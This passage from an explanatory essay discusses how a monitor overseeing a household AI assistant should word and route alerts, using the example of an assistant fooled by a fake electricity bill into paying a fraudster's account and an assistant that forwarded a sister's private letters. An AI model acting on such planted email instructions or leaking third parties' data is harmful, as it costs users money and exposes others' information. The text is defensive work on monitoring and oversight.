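where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 0.5 the factor is about 1.65, and the usual method (Laplace noise with a scale of 1/ε = 2) gives an error larger than 6 only about 5% of the time. A website that collected 40 scans would stand out, and one that collected a single scan would not. So the summary can reveal a campaign but can't detect or help investigate the household user's own loss. It also protects only the released total, and the individual reports need separate protection on their way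 to the provider.

### One alert, written twice

Suppose the assistant has found a fake electricity bill and tries to pay it. The monitor holds the payment and could send this:

> A payment is on hold. Your assistant tried to send $120 from account 3305 8821 47 to account 7719 4406 52. The email reads: "Our bank details have changed. Please pay your balance to 7719 4406 52 by Friday."

Or it could send this:

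> This payment is on hold. Your assistant tried to pay $120 from your current account for this month's electricity. The money would go to a different account from the one that received your last 11 electricity payments. The new account number came from an email that arrived today, from an address you had never received email from before. You have not approved this payee. You can check by calling the company on the number printed on an earlier bill.

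A reviewer has to know whether the payee is new, where the account number came from, whether the user approved it and how much money is at stake. The masked alert includes all four, so the reviewer can decide to keep holding the payment. With the alert that shows the account numbers, the reviewer still has to look up the earlier account, because hardly anyone knows the electricity company's account number by heart.

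Releasing the payment, however, requires someone to compare the new account number with the one the company gives over the phone. The user can do this on her bank's own page after signing in. The masked alert is also reliable only if the monitor compared the right accounts, which an investigator can check later using the keyed fingerprints.

The monitor in the earlier calculation raised 109 alerts in 100 days. If each one quoted an account number, the user would have 109 extra copies of such numbers in her notifications, 100 of them from false alerts.

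An alert can also contain too little. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* sets out a format for developers that includes a category (such as a potentially unintended data transfer), the model, the time and a general reason derived from the category. A company can use these fields to count incidents, but the household user couldn't use them to decide whether to release $120.

### Whom should the monitor tell?

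The monitor should usually tell the user first, because the money and most of the information are hers and she knows what she meant by "handle my household admin". The alert has to reach her through a channel the assistant doesn't control, so a phone notification is better than an email. The monitor can report routine actions at the end of the day, in a plain-language receipt of the kind Luitel proposes, which lists what the agent did, what it tried and what it was refused.

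If money is about to leave an account, the monitor should alert the bank at the same time as the user, because she may be asleep. The bank needs only a message such as "Hold this payment, the payee is unverified." The monitor should tell the provider only the category of problem unless the user chooses to share more, and should tell her employer only about work accounts.

An alert also discloses information, so the monitor's alerts should meet the same standards it applies to the agent. A warning about a payment to a divorce lawyer shouldn't go to both holders of a joint account, and "medical letter disclosed" shouldn't appear on a locked screen.

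In a few cases the monitor can't report to the user first. She may be using the agent for fraud herself, and US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her transactions to the authorities as suspicious. OpenAI says it may also escalate the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, for human review.

People outside the household sometimes need to know as well. If the assistant has already forwarded the sister's letters, the user should tell her so that she can protect herself. Under the GDPR, a company responsible for the data generally has 72 hours after discovering a breach to notify the regulator, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high.
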